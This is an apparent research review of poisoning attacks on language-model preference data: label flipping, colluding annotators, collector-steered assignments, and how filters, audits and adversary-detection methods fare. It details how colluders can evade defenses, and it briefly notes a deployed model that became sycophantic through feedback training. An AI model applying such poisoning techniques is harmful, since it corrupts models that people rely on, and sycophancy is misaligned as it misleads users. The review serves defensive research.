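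Reversed votes don't have to resemble one another, though. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) look for a smaller set of reversals that would have the same effect on the reward model as an existing attack. If the reward model's features are fixed, only the reversals' combined effect on each feature matters. With just one feature, reversing one vote between answers that differ by two units would have the same effect as reversing two votes between answers that differ by one.

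Kusaka and colleagues report significant savings, especially when the reward model has few features relative to the number of comparisons, which they think is usual in practice. Their theory assumes that the attacker can see the labelled data and adjust the probability of each label, which is more control than a few annotators would have.

An attack optimized in this way could be easier to catch, because its votes may look more like scattered errors, which a filter based on a fitted model is designed to remove. It could also be harder to catch if many sets of reversals have the same effect, because an attacker might pick one that avoids the comparisons a developer is likely to check.

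Yang and colleagues also prove a bound that helps defenders. An attacker who wants to produce a particular model exactly must reverse at least ‖g‖/(2β) votes, where g is the gradient of the loss on the clean data, evaluated at that model, and ‖g‖ is its length. The gradient is zero for the model that the clean data would produce, and it generally grows as the attacker's target moves away from that model. An attack of that size may not exist, because the available comparisons may not combine in the way the attacker needs.

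### Which filters did these attacks face?

The defenses that the researchers tried differ considerably from those described earlier:

| Experiment | Share poisoned | Defense tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | 0.3% | Removing unusual comparisons | No significant effect |
| | 0.3% | Removing badly fitted comparisons | No significant effect |
| | 0.3% | ALIBI, which randomizes labels to limit the influence of each one | No significant effect |
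| Pathmanathan and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 5% | Removing the 10% of comparisons with the highest loss | Missed most of the poison |
| | 5% | Removing the 10% with the lowest loss | Caught about 60% of one kind of poison |
| Fu and colleagues, Llama-2-7b | Not a filter test | Four alternatives to the DPO loss | Average effect fell from 30.0 to between 22.7 and 28.6 |
| Hilel and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 10% in the main test | None | |

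Removing badly fitted comparisons is a form of consistency filtering, because the comparisons with the highest loss are those with the lowest reward gap, which Yeh and Li's filter also targets. Wu and colleagues let the defender know how many votes were false and removed one and a half times that many comparisons, but the attack still succeeded nearly every time.

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that removing the comparisons the poisoned model fitted best caught about 60% of the false votes that the attacker had chosen with the clean model. The poisoned model had therefore fitted many of these votes unusually well, whereas the filter assumes that false votes will fit poorly. Koh and colleagues had found something similar with linear classifiers, and this result is evidence that it can happen with preference data too. Removing the best-fitted comparisons isn't a good general defense, because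 it would also discard many clear, honest ones, and it missed most of the poison when the attacker chose the votes at random.

The defenses helped in some cases. When attackers reversed 10% of the Amazon votes, ALIBI cut the success rate from 100% to about 60% for attacks that promoted a target and to about 40% for those that demoted one. Removing badly fitted comparisons was less effective on that dataset.

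None of these defenses compares several people's votes on the same pair of responses or estimates each annotator's reliability. The evidence on those methods comes from the crowdsourcing experiments by Miao and colleagues and by Ueda and colleagues, which inferred labels but didn't train a language model on them. Researchers have therefore shown that colluders can get false labels past reliability weighting, and that a small number of false labels can change a model, but in separate experiments with different data.

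Applying Wu and colleagues' result to the illustrative pool takes some care, because the attacks that need the fewest false labels depend on choosing the right comparisons. If the result carried over, an attacker would need about 30 false labels. The eight colluders could easily produce that many if they chose their own work, but not if comparisons were assigned at random and they needed a majority on each one. For annotators who can only vote, how the developer assigns work may therefore matter more than which agreement rule it uses.

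### Steering a model with honest votes

A collector, who decides which annotator judges which item, can skew preference data without any false votes. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) studied this in *Feedback Gerrymandering*. Suppose Alice is more likely than Bob to call health advice unsafe, and Bob is more likely than Alice to call political answers unsafe. If Alice judges politics and Bob judges health, swapping their tasks makes "unsafe" votes more likely on both topics, even though both people still vote honestly and do the same amount of work.

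The collector uses past judgments to predict how each person would rate each new item, then assigns people to items so that the total predicted rating is as high or as low as possible. Each person's workload and the number of people judging each item stay fixed, and so does any demographic mix the organization has set. Liu and colleagues simulated this with datasets in which many people had already judged the same items. They trained a model only on the real judgments that a given assignment would have collected.

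In one test, 104 people each judged the safety of three chatbot answers. A model trained on the steered assignment flagged 63 percentage points more new answers as unsafe than models trained on random assignments did. That result looks exceptional, since the increase in three other tests on related data was between 5 and 9 points, and in one of these it was small enough to be chance. Models trained on different random assignments also disagreed with one another in that test, on 13% of decisions on average, so part of the problem is how few people judged each item.

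Effects on a second dataset, in which 48 people rated hazards in road videos, were smaller but more consistent. Steering upwards raised the model's scores by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, and steering downwards lowered them by 3.5. The share of videos flagged as highly hazardous rose by 12 percentage points with upward steering and fell by 9 with downward steering. When the researchers shuffled which past videos each person's judgments referred to, the gap between the upward-steered and downward-steered models fell from 7.0 points to roughly zero, which shows that the collector's influence came from knowing what each person thought about specific content.

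The possible effect on majorities is even larger. Liu and colleagues prove that a population can favor one side of every comparison and still produce any pattern of majorities, depending on who judges which comparison. In the smallest case, there are 27 people and three comparisons, and the full group would favor the same ranking by 15 to 12 on each. If each person judges just one comparison, the collector can assign people so that any of the three comes out 7 to 2 in favor of that ranking or 6 to 3 against it. This population is a mathematical construction, so a collector may have less influence over the majorities in real groups.

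Steering majorities with honest votes may not require many more changes than falsifying votes. Using the recorded safety judgments, Liu and colleagues compared how many votes they would have to reverse to get a chosen set of majorities with how many they would have to replace with other people's honest votes. In the 87 cases where the target was reachable and required some change, replacing votes took one to two times as many changes as reversing them. In 29 of the 120 cases they tried, no permitted assignment could reach the target. These calculations assumed knowledge of everyone's current judgments, which a real collector wouldn't have.

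A filter that looks for false votes would find none on a skewed panel of honest annotators. Every annotator could pass repeated questions and transitivity checks. Removing outliers might even increase the skew, because the few dissenters may hold the majority view in the wider population.

The experiments used safety and hazard ratings instead of preference comparisons, and the collector was an insider. But annotators who choose their own tasks partly play the collector's role. A group with similar views could concentrate on one subject and vote on all of it. Because their votes would be honest, they wouldn't be colluders, but the trained model could shift in much the same way.

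The most effective remedy that Liu and colleagues tested was to set half of the assignments by a rule that ignores past judgments. On the road videos, this reduced the gap between the upward-steered and downward-steered models from 7.0 points to 2.8 and required no extra ratings. Requiring each person to judge a set number of items from each content group also helped on the videos, but not on the chatbot answers.

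### Cases outside the laboratory

People have coordinated false training feedback against a deployed system before, although that system was a classifier and not a language model. Elie Bursztein, a security researcher at Google, reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting spam as legitimate mail.

Organized campaigns have also targeted the web pages that chatbots learn from or search. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda was publishing false claims on a huge scale, and that ten leading chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. The chatbots may have found the claims through web search, so this isn't clear evidence that their training data was poisoned.

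Ordinary users' votes have changed a deployed language model without any attacker being involved. Hilel and colleagues point to OpenAI's disclosure in April 2025 that training on user feedback had unexpectedly made a model sycophantic, or too eager to please.

None of the experiments described here documents a confirmed attack on a deployed language model's preference data. That is only weak evidence that such attacks haven't happened, because companies rarely publish individual votes, and an attack on one narrow subject could leave a model's overall test scores almost unchanged.

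## When do consistency filters remove honest corrections?

A consistency filter removes honest corrections when most annotators make the same mistake about a question and a few get it right. This can happen even when every annotator is honest, though colluders can cause more honest corrections to be removed through swamping.

### When a unanimous vote is worse than a single one

Suppose five annotators judge a comparison independently, each is right with probability p, and the filter keeps only unanimous comparisons. All five are right with probability p⁵ and all five are wrong with probability (1 − p)⁵, so the share of unanimous votes that are right is

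p⁵ / (p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵)

If five annotators are each independently right with probability p = 0.75, a unanimous vote is right with probability 0.2373 / (0.2373 + 0.0010), or 99.6%. But some questions are misleading. If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, that probability falls to 0.0102 / (0.0102 + 0.0778), or about 12%, so unanimous votes are wrong 88% of the time, compared with 60% for a single vote.

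Unanimity among five people raises the odds of being right to the fifth power. Odds of 3 to 1 become 243 to 1, while odds of 2 to 3 become 32 to 243. The same reversal affects the other things a filter might look at:

| | Ordinary question (p = 0.75) | Misleading question (p = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| One vote is right | 75% | 40% |
| A majority of five is right | 90% | 32% |
| A unanimous five is right | 99.6% | 12% |
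| One dissenter against four is right | 4% | 77% |

The turning point at one half comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each is right less than half the time, adding annotators makes the majority less reliable. With 19 annotators who are each right 40% of the time, a majority is right only about 19% of the time.

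The theorem's two conditions are also hard to satisfy together. Annotators who never communicate still share evidence, habits of thought and popular beliefs, which makes their votes correlated. Looking at one question at a time removes this correlation, because the shared influences are then fixed. But on some questions those influences will lead most people to the wrong answer, so annotators will not be right more than half the time on those questions.

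A developer could easily miss this. If 5% of comparisons are misleading in the sense above and the rest are ordinary, the average correlation between annotators' errors is only about 0.03. By the formula Hossain and colleagues used, five annotators would still be worth about 4.5 independent ones.

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) asked people which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and deliberately included items that most people got wrong. Koriat then formed hypothetical pairs of participants and took the more confident partner's answer. On the items most people got right, this answer was correct 86% of the time, compared with 82% for the better partner alone. On the items most people got wrong, it was correct 20% of the time, compared with 27% for the better partner and 32% for the less confident partner.

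In *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, Koriat (2018) found across 16 experiments that people were more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones on items that more than half of people got right, and less confident in them on the others. A filter that keeps only confident votes therefore has the same weakness as one that selects for agreement. Koriat also notes that representative samples of questions tend to favor the correct answer, so misleading questions are probably a minority. Their share of preference data is unknown.

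### What annotators disagree about

Most minority votes in preference data don't correct anything. Many express a preference, such as for a shorter answer, that is neither true nor false. In the sample that Zhang and colleagues examined in 2024, length was the most common cause of disagreement and played a part in 38% of the divided comparisons in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2.

Based on their figures, roughly 5% of all comparisons in MultiPref and 6% in HelpSteer2 might contain a factual correction. Each estimate is the share of comparisons on which annotators diverged multiplied by the share of disagreements that involved a mistake in an answer. The number of honest corrections of this kind is probably lower, because in some of these comparisons the minority will be the people who missed the mistake.

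Zhang and colleagues also tested how reward models score comparisons that divide annotators. They trained one to predict helpfulness on HelpSteer2's five-point scale, using labels that combined the annotators' scores. Where annotators agreed on a winner, the model scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average. Where they disagreed, the gap was still 1.22 points, and where annotators had strong opposing preferences, it was 1.34. Training on every individual vote instead of the combined label didn't solve the problem. A minority vote can therefore have little effect on a reward model even if no filter removes it.

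Later work suggests that annotators often disagree for reasons other than carelessness, although much of that work studies offensive language and emotion. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used a hate-speech dataset in which annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. The words highlighted by annotators who chose different labels overlapped about as much as those highlighted by annotators who chose the same label (averages of 0.59 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1). Annotators who disagreed seem to have noticed the same things but applied different thresholds for hate speech.

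In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), an expert judged 69% of minority labels valid in one dataset and 76% in another. "Valid" often meant that the annotator had picked one of several reasonable categories, so these figures don't show that the majority was wrong that often.

MultiPref collected preference votes from two crowd workers and two screened experts on each comparison. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them, or about 265. A filter that requires a clear majority would discard all of these two-to-two splits, including any where the experts had corrected a common mistake. Jha doesn't establish which group was right, and the two experts disagreed with each other on half of all comparisons, so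 their votes don't reliably show which answer is better.

If a developer used a language model to settle such cases, its judgments would probably match the crowd's more often than the experts'. All three models that Jha tested as judges agreed more with the crowd workers, by about 4 to 7 percentage points.

### Selecting consistent annotators changes the labels

Filters that remove whole annotators can shift the labels in one direction. In their April 2026 analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators gave higher harm ratings. The ratings came from *PluriHarms* (2026), which recruited 100 people through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific and had each of them score how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100.

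Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme by the variation they would expect if the same ratings were grouped at random. A low ratio counts as consistent. The correlation between this ratio and an annotator's average harm rating was −0.65, which is strong for data of this kind.

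To see how selecting annotators for consistency affects labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the majority label changed on 17 prompts when they drew from the more consistent half and on 11 when they drew from the less consistent half. Some of the 17 were therefore probably close calls that any change of pool might have changed. They don't explain how these counts relate to their more prominent figure of 18.6% of prompts.

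The consistency measure may also penalize careful raters, because two prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity. One prompt in the dataset asks for a description of children teasing a stray cat, and another asks for an account of them abusing it over several days. Someone who gives 90 to anything about animal cruelty will look more consistent than someone who rates these two far apart, so the filter may favor people who react to the topic over some who read the details.

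Balancing the pool by age, politics or background probably wouldn't correct the shift, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. The study doesn't show which half was right about harm.

### How often do filters delete votes that prove correct?

Nobody appears to have measured when consistency filters remove honest corrections from preference votes. A researcher would need the individual votes, a record of what the filter removed, and an independent check of who was right, and preference datasets rarely include all three.

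The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from *Beyond Majority Vote*, in which Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked medical professionals, students and AI researchers to mark factual errors in chatbots' medical advice, section by section. Of the 1,741 sections checked by at least two people, annotators disagreed on 402 and unanimously reported an error in only six. Almost every error report was therefore contradicted by at least one other annotator.

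Cecil and Freedman then had medical experts review the disputed sections, along with others in which GPT-5 had found an error. Of the individual error reports, 87% were correct according to the experts and 75% according to a separate group of fact-checkers. A unanimity filter would have discarded all 402 disputed sections and kept only six sections with a reported error.

Isolated votes did well here because it is easier to miss a real error than to report a false one. An annotator can miss an error through a moment's inattention, but reporting one usually means having noticed something. Individual annotators found only about a fifth of the errors in the final reference set. If five people each had an independent 20% chance of noticing an error, at least one would report it 67% of the time, but a majority would report it only 6% of the time. Preference votes could work the same way when one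 answer contains a subtle mistake, but a vote gives no reason, so the developer can't tell whether the annotator noticed an error or voted on taste.

The 87% figure is probably too high. The experts saw the annotators' comments before giving their final verdicts, and they found errors in 83% of everything they reviewed. They reviewed only sections where something suggested an error, so there was no control group to show how often they would find errors in other sections. When two experts reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, which is barely better than chance because both nearly always reported an error.

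*Balancing Quality and Variation* provides some evidence on removing people instead of votes. It tested three common methods for finding spammers on two datasets in which other checks had already identified them. One dataset was a survey of 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers. None of the methods classified these workers more accurately at any cutoff than a rule that removed nobody, so each method removed at least as many honest people as spammers at every cutoff.

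On the other dataset, which had 19 spammers among 123 annotators, two of the three methods beat that baseline. They did best when they removed only 2% to 4% of annotators. Both datasets recorded opinions, so the honest annotators the methods removed held unusual views but had not necessarily corrected anyone.

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, publishes users' corrections if enough other users with differing views rate them as helpful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) ran the feature's algorithm on more than 15,000 simulated datasets to count how many helpful corrections it would leave unpublished. Fewer than 20% went unpublished in most conditions, but more than 40% did under strong rater bias. These numbers depend on how the researchers modelled the raters, so they are a weak guide to what happens with preference data.

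### Why average results can improve anyway

There are good reasons to filter. Most isolated votes on ordinary questions are mistakes, and *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) calls majority voting "often a strong baseline", though it warns that the method may drown out valid minority voices. Yeh and Li's best filter raised the average reward on all four of their datasets. Filtering also doesn't always leave only the easy questions. In *PADMÉ* (2026), filtering with language-model judges raised agreement among people, but people did not feel significantly more certain about the pairs it kept. That test covered only 150 pairs, so it could have missed a modest difference.

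Even so, a filter can make the labels on a few subjects much worse. For example, a developer might have 10,000 comparisons with five votes each. Annotators are right 75% of the time on 9,500 of them and 40% of the time on the other 500. The developer keeps only the unanimous comparisons.

| | Ordinary | Misleading | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons before filtering | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Votes that are right | 75% | 40% | 73% |
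| Comparisons after filtering | 2,264 | 44 | 2,308 |
| Labels that are right | 99.6% | 12% | 98% |

Overall accuracy rises from 73% to 98%, so almost any average would show a large improvement. But accuracy on the misleading questions falls from 40% to 12%, and these questions account for about 80% of the remaining errors.

The filter removes most of the misleading comparisons, leaving far fewer false labels on such comparisons, which might weaken their effect on the model. But the remaining votes are much more one-sided. Wrong votes outnumbered right ones by three to two before filtering and by nearly eight to one afterwards, so a model trained on these data learns about the subject from labels that are almost all false.

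In the same example, about 4,060 comparisons split four to one. The dissenter is wrong in 93% of them, which supports the defenders' main claim. In the other 270 or so, the dissenter is right, and almost half of those cases come from the 5% of comparisons that are misleading. Discarding lone votes is sensible on average, but it disproportionately removes correct votes on misleading comparisons, where a correction would be most useful.

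Jha's results show how well an average can hide this. Ranking the six models in MultiPref by the experts' votes gives the same order as ranking them by the crowd workers' votes, even though the two groups often chose different winners, because the reversals mostly cancelled out. The match was also partly luck, since the order changed in 28% of the simulations in which Jha resampled the comparisons, and Jha estimates that a ranking of ten models would change 86% of the time. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so it could learn errors that never show up in a ranking.

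Testing on filtered data makes the losses even harder to see, because the results describe only the items that remain. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) makes this point about agreement figures. If a developer filters the training and test sets by the same rule, the test will be missing most of the questions where the filter did harm. Developers who aim for high agreement also have little reason to look for those questions. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, argues that standard agreement measures reward removing annotators who disagree with the others, whether or not they are right.

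### Why votes alone cannot separate the two groups

An honest minority and a small group of colluders can cast exactly the same votes. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 comparisons in a dataset concern one medicine. On each of these, three annotators vote for answer A and two vote for answer B. The votes for B all come from the same small group of people, who vote much like everyone else on other subjects. This could have happened in two ways:

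| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer on the 100 comparisons | A | B |
| The people who voted for B | Colluders promoting a false claim | Pharmacists correcting a misconception |
| The people who voted for A | Honest and right | Honest and wrong |
| Votes on the other 9,900 comparisons | The same as in World 2 | The same as in World 1 |
| Correct filtering decision | Drop the votes for B | Keep the votes for B |

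The table of votes is identical in both worlds, including who cast each vote and how that person voted on everything else. A rule that uses only this table must give the same result in both. If it keeps the group's votes, it fails in World 1, and if it drops them, it fails in World 2.

Randomizing the decision doesn't help. If the rule keeps the votes with probability q, it is wrong with probability q in World 1 and 1 − q in World 2. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the rule is wrong at least half the time. This holds for every filter that uses only the votes, including reliability weighting and transitivity checks.

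The majority could be right on all of the other 9,900 comparisons whether the group consists of pharmacists or colluders, so assuming that most annotators are usually right doesn't solve the problem. The group's interest in the medicine doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since pharmacists would choose to judge those questions because they know the subject, and colluders because the medicine is their target.

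Some attacks may still be detectable despite the proof. Clumsy colluders may vote in ways that honest people almost never would, and a filter can use that difference. More generally, the chance of wrongly keeping the colluders plus the chance of wrongly dropping the honest minority is at least 1 − D, where D is the total variation distance between the distributions of votes in the two worlds. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Colluders gain by making D small, which they can do by imitating people with real expertise.

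Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, describe the same problem when separate organizations train a shared model on their own preference data. Their example contrasts a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions with an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. Common defenses assume that honest participants send similar updates to the model, which is false when honest participants want different things. Jiang and colleagues call this an open problem.

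When colluders and an honest minority cast identical votes, a developer can still act on the likelier explanation. If nine out of ten groups that vote this way are colluders, dropping all of them is right 90% of the time, and no rule based on the votes could do better. But this also drops every honest minority that voted the same way, and the developer can't learn the nine-in-ten figure from the votes.

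## What outside evidence can separate colluders from honest dissenters?

A developer can separate colluders from honest dissenters only with information that the votes don't contain, such as an expert's check, an annotator's reasons or proof of who holds an account. A few hundred checks can expose a large bloc of false votes. A bloc that lies about one narrow subject is much harder to find, because random checks seldom cover that subject and the bloc's members look like any other group who share a view.

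### What a few trusted ratings can do

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves that a manager who rates a few items can sort a large dataset even if most of the workers are lying. In the paper's setting, n workers rate n items, each with a true quality between 0 and 1. A share α of the workers is reliable, meaning that their errors are independent and their ratings match the manager's on average. The manager doesn't know which workers these are, and the others can collude with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave.

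Each worker rates at most k randomly assigned items, the manager rates k₀, and the aim is to select the best share β of the items. The theorem requires

k ≥ C₁ / (β · α³ · ε⁴) and k₀ ≥ C₂ · log(1/(αβε)) / (β · ε²)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that the theorem doesn't specify. With probability at least 99%, the average quality of the selected items is then within ε of the best possible selection. The number of items, n, appears in neither formula.

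The algorithm starts from a mostly empty table with one row per worker and one column per item. For each worker, it fills in a set of top items that fits the worker's ratings, while limiting how many different patterns the rows can contain. Reliable workers agree about quality, so their rows form one large block of near-matches. After the workers finish, the manager rates some randomly chosen items, scores each row against those ratings and averages the αn rows that score highest. A rounding step turns that average into the final selection.

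Reliable workers can be a minority because the manager only has to recognize them. If they are a fifth of the workforce, there can be at most five separate groups of that size, so the manager is in effect choosing between at most five answer keys. The number of random checks needed to estimate a key's accuracy depends on the precision required and hardly at all on the key's length, much as a poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. Without the manager's ratings, colluders could imitate the reliable workers exactly but with the items shuffled, and nobody could tell which group was reliable.

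To apply this to preference data, we can treat each comparison as the claim "the first answer is better", with quality 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If the answers appear in random order, about half of these claims are true, so β is 0.5. In the illustrative pool of 10,000 comparisons, 96% of the annotators are honest. If the unknown constant is 1, the manager would have to rate about 600 comparisons for an ε of 0.1. If only a fifth of the annotators were honest, the number would rise to about 920.

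The demands on the annotators are unrealistic, though. A version of the theorem that allows more items than workers would require over a million ratings from each of the 200 annotators, again assuming a constant of 1. Steinhardt and colleagues say their requirement for workers is probably not the lowest possible, so the theorem is better read as proof that a small audit can work in principle than as a plan for one.

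The guarantee also covers only average quality. If colluders reversed all 100 labels about one medicine, roughly 50 false claims would replace true ones among the 5,000 selected, and the average would fall by 0.01. An ε of 0.1 allows a drop ten times as large. Reducing ε to 0.01 would require over 100,000 ratings from the manager, but there are only 10,000 comparisons to check.

In the theorem, "reliable" also means agreeing with the manager. If the manager wrongly believes in tilting the head back for a nosebleed, the nurse who disagrees is unreliable on that question by this definition. The theorem therefore depends on trusting whoever does the checking instead of trusting the majority.

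*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) showed that the share of honest workers can be far smaller. If each worker judges r items and honest workers err with probability p, a fixed number of verified answers is enough to recover nearly all the true values as long as the honest share exceeds 1/(2 − 2p)^r. For ten items and no errors, that is 1 in 1,024. But the proof requires more than n^r workers for a dataset of n items, which is 10⁴⁰ workers if each judges ten of 10,000 comparisons. The paper also gives an example in which recovering every value requires verifying a fixed proportion of the dataset, so a small audit can't guarantee finding every isolated falsehood.

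*Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) gives a related guarantee for people who pool their experience to make better predictions. Adding users never makes the results much worse, even if the overwhelming majority are adversarial. Users in that setting find out afterwards how good each item was, but annotators who vote on a chatbot's answers usually don't.

### How many checks does an audit need?

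A trusted audit is a check of selected comparisons by people or tests whose correctness doesn't depend on the annotator pool. If a share q of the comparisons that survive filtering has false labels, the probability that n random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.5%, this reaches 95% at 598 checks. The number needed is always about 3 divided by the share of false labels:

| Share of retained comparisons with false labels | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
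|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the auditor never misses a false label. An auditor who catches only 80% of false labels would need 748 checks instead of 598.

A false label is not proof of an attack, because even without colluders, honest majorities in the illustrative pool get about 5.8% of comparisons wrong. An audit of 598 comparisons would then find about 35 ordinary mistakes and three planted ones, and the auditor couldn't tell from any single wrong label which kind it was.

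It helps to sort the results by subject. About six of the 598 checks would fall on the 100 comparisons about the medicine. If all six labels were wrong, chance would be a very poor explanation. If colluders had falsified only half of the 100, or 0.5% of the dataset, the auditor would expect to find three wrong labels among the six. But with 100 subjects of equal size, there is nearly a 30% chance that ordinary error alone would produce at least that many wrong labels in one or more subjects, so the developer would need further checks on the medicine before accusing anyone.

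### Random checks or conflicts?

A developer can find more planted labels per audit by checking comparisons where trusted and ordinary votes disagree. Suppose trusted annotators, who are right 90% of the time, vote on 2,000 randomly chosen comparisons from the pool, of which ten have planted labels and 116 have ordinary mistakes. Their votes would conflict with about 300 labels. Auditing those conflicts would find nine of the ten planted labels, while auditing 300 random comparisons would find one or two. The developer also has to pay for the 2,000 trusted votes, which reduces the saving.

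An audit of conflicts can't find mistakes that the trusted annotators share with everyone else, which are the ones an honest correction would fix. It also gives a misleading estimate of the overall error rate, since the developer has picked comparisons that were likely to be wrong. Random checks avoid both problems if the auditor knows the right answer, but they are slow to find anything rare, so a sensible audit would use both methods.

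Both kinds of outside evidence need to cover discarded votes. In the invented dataset with 5% misleading questions, about 7% of lone dissenters were right. Checking 100 discarded lone dissents would therefore find about seven honest corrections, but an audit limited to retained labels would miss all of them.

Developers can also test annotators with golden questions, whose answers the developers already know. According to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), golden questions should have highly certain answers and look like normal questions. In the paper's experiments, such questions revealed annotators' behavior better than attention checks, which instruct people to pick a specific answer.

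Golden questions would catch colluders only if some of the questions concerned the colluders' target. If five of the 100 comparisons about the medicine were golden questions, an account that lied on all 100 would get five easy questions wrong, but if none were, it could have a perfect record. The problem is worse because developers must be certain of the answers to golden questions, so they tend to avoid disputed subjects, where both colluders and honest dissenters are most likely to differ from the majority.

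*Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a test that doesn't require known correct answers. A developer shows users one answer from a strong model and one from a weaker model, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the strong model's. Colluders could pass by choosing the better answer whenever their target wasn't involved. An expert who preferred the weaker model's answer because it got a fact right would lose credit.

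Comparing annotators with an expert has a similar drawback. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the comparison works poorly for preferences because honest people may legitimately want different things, and proposes checking each annotator's consistency instead. But the paper assumes that bad annotators are careless and vote at random, so colluders who follow a script would pass the check.

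Asking annotators for reasons gives an auditor claims to check. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle sensitive information, required a written explanation with every judgement and collected extra votes when there was no clear majority. It also manually reviewed annotators with many flagged responses and removed all the work of those it confirmed to be low-quality. A nurse could explain why leaning forward is safer, and an auditor could look that up. Colluders could use a language model to write plausible reasons, but a false factual claim is still easier to check than a bare vote.

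### Who can audit a question with no right answer?

Many comparisons have no fact to look up. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators might have, and each implies a different audit:

| Role | What a vote is | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | A guess at what the developers would decide | Whether it matches the developers' own label |
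| Evidence | A report about a fact, or about what a community thinks | Whether the fact is true, or whether the sample represents the community |
| Authority | A decision by a representative of the public | Whether the voter was fairly chosen and voted only once |

Coyne argues that agreement between annotators is a sensible test when they are all applying the same standard, but not when they represent a population with different views. The last column partly extends this argument to auditing. Developers can overrule any vote they disagree with in the first role, but in the third, overruling a vote because it is unusual would defeat the purpose of asking.

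What counts as an attack depends on whether the question has a factual answer. If it does, colluders are people who vote for an answer they know is false. Votes on how blunt a chatbot should be can't be false in that sense, and an auditor who marked them right or wrong would only be adding another opinion. An attack on that kind of question has to involve some other wrongdoing, such as one person posing as twenty.

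Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the right role for each. A developer could ask one question about accuracy, which experts can audit, and another about tone, for which the audit would cover only how annotators were selected. This won't settle every case, because even medical diagnosis doesn't always have a well-defined right answer, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out.

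### Looking for annotators who err together

If honest annotators make independent errors, a group that makes the same errors stands out. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, look for such groups in a table that records how often each pair of annotators gives the same answer. Under the Dawid-Skene model, each honest annotator's row follows from that person's confusion matrix. With K possible labels, all the honest rows can be built from at most K² patterns, or four when there are two possible answers.

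The method removes irregularities from the table, then tries to express each annotator's pattern of agreement as a mixture of other annotators' patterns. It uses the result to split the annotators into two clusters. The clustering doesn't show which group is honest, so the developer has to either name one trusted annotator or assume that most annotators are honest. The method then merges the suspect group's votes into a single vote, which limits the colluders' influence.

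Traganitis and Giannakis assume that colluders can't see the honest votes and that there are more than K² honest annotators. They tested the method with 60 simulated annotators and on six real datasets to which they added colluders. When the simulated colluders answered truthfully except on their targets, the method found them almost perfectly. Colluders who imitated ordinary human error were harder to detect. When they were 30% of annotators and falsified only a small share of the items, the method put everyone in one group and so detected nobody. In the tests on real data, the colluders falsified 50% or 90% of the items, far more than an attacker interested in one medicine would need to.

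*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) uses a simpler model in which each annotator has the same accuracy on every question. When questions have two possible answers, an annotator with accuracy p has a skill of s = 2p − 1. After adjusting for chance, the agreement between two independent annotators should equal the product of their skills. Annotators who are right 80% and 75% of the time have skills of 0.6 and 0.5, so their adjusted agreement should be 0.3. The table of agreements between every pair of annotators then depends on only one number per person, which is what "rank one" means.

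Each colleague's agreement with an annotator gives a separate estimate of that annotator's skill. The algorithm discards the F highest and F lowest estimates, averages the rest, and repeats this for everyone until the estimates stop changing. F is the largest number of colluders any annotator shares work with. Ma and Olshevsky prove that the method recovers the honest annotators' skills exactly when the network of shared work is (2F + 1)-robust, meaning that in any two separate groups, at least one group has a member who shares work with at least 2F + 1 people outside that group.

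When work is assigned at random, the method can in theory tolerate a share of colluders that falls very slowly as the workforce grows. That share is still about 16% for a workforce larger than the world's population. In tests on 17 public datasets with simulated colluders, the method was the most accurate on 16, and the exception was a dataset whose ordinary workers seemed unreliable. On some large datasets, it coped when around half the workers were corrupt. Its accuracy fell when Traganitis and Giannakis tested it against colluders who imitated human error.

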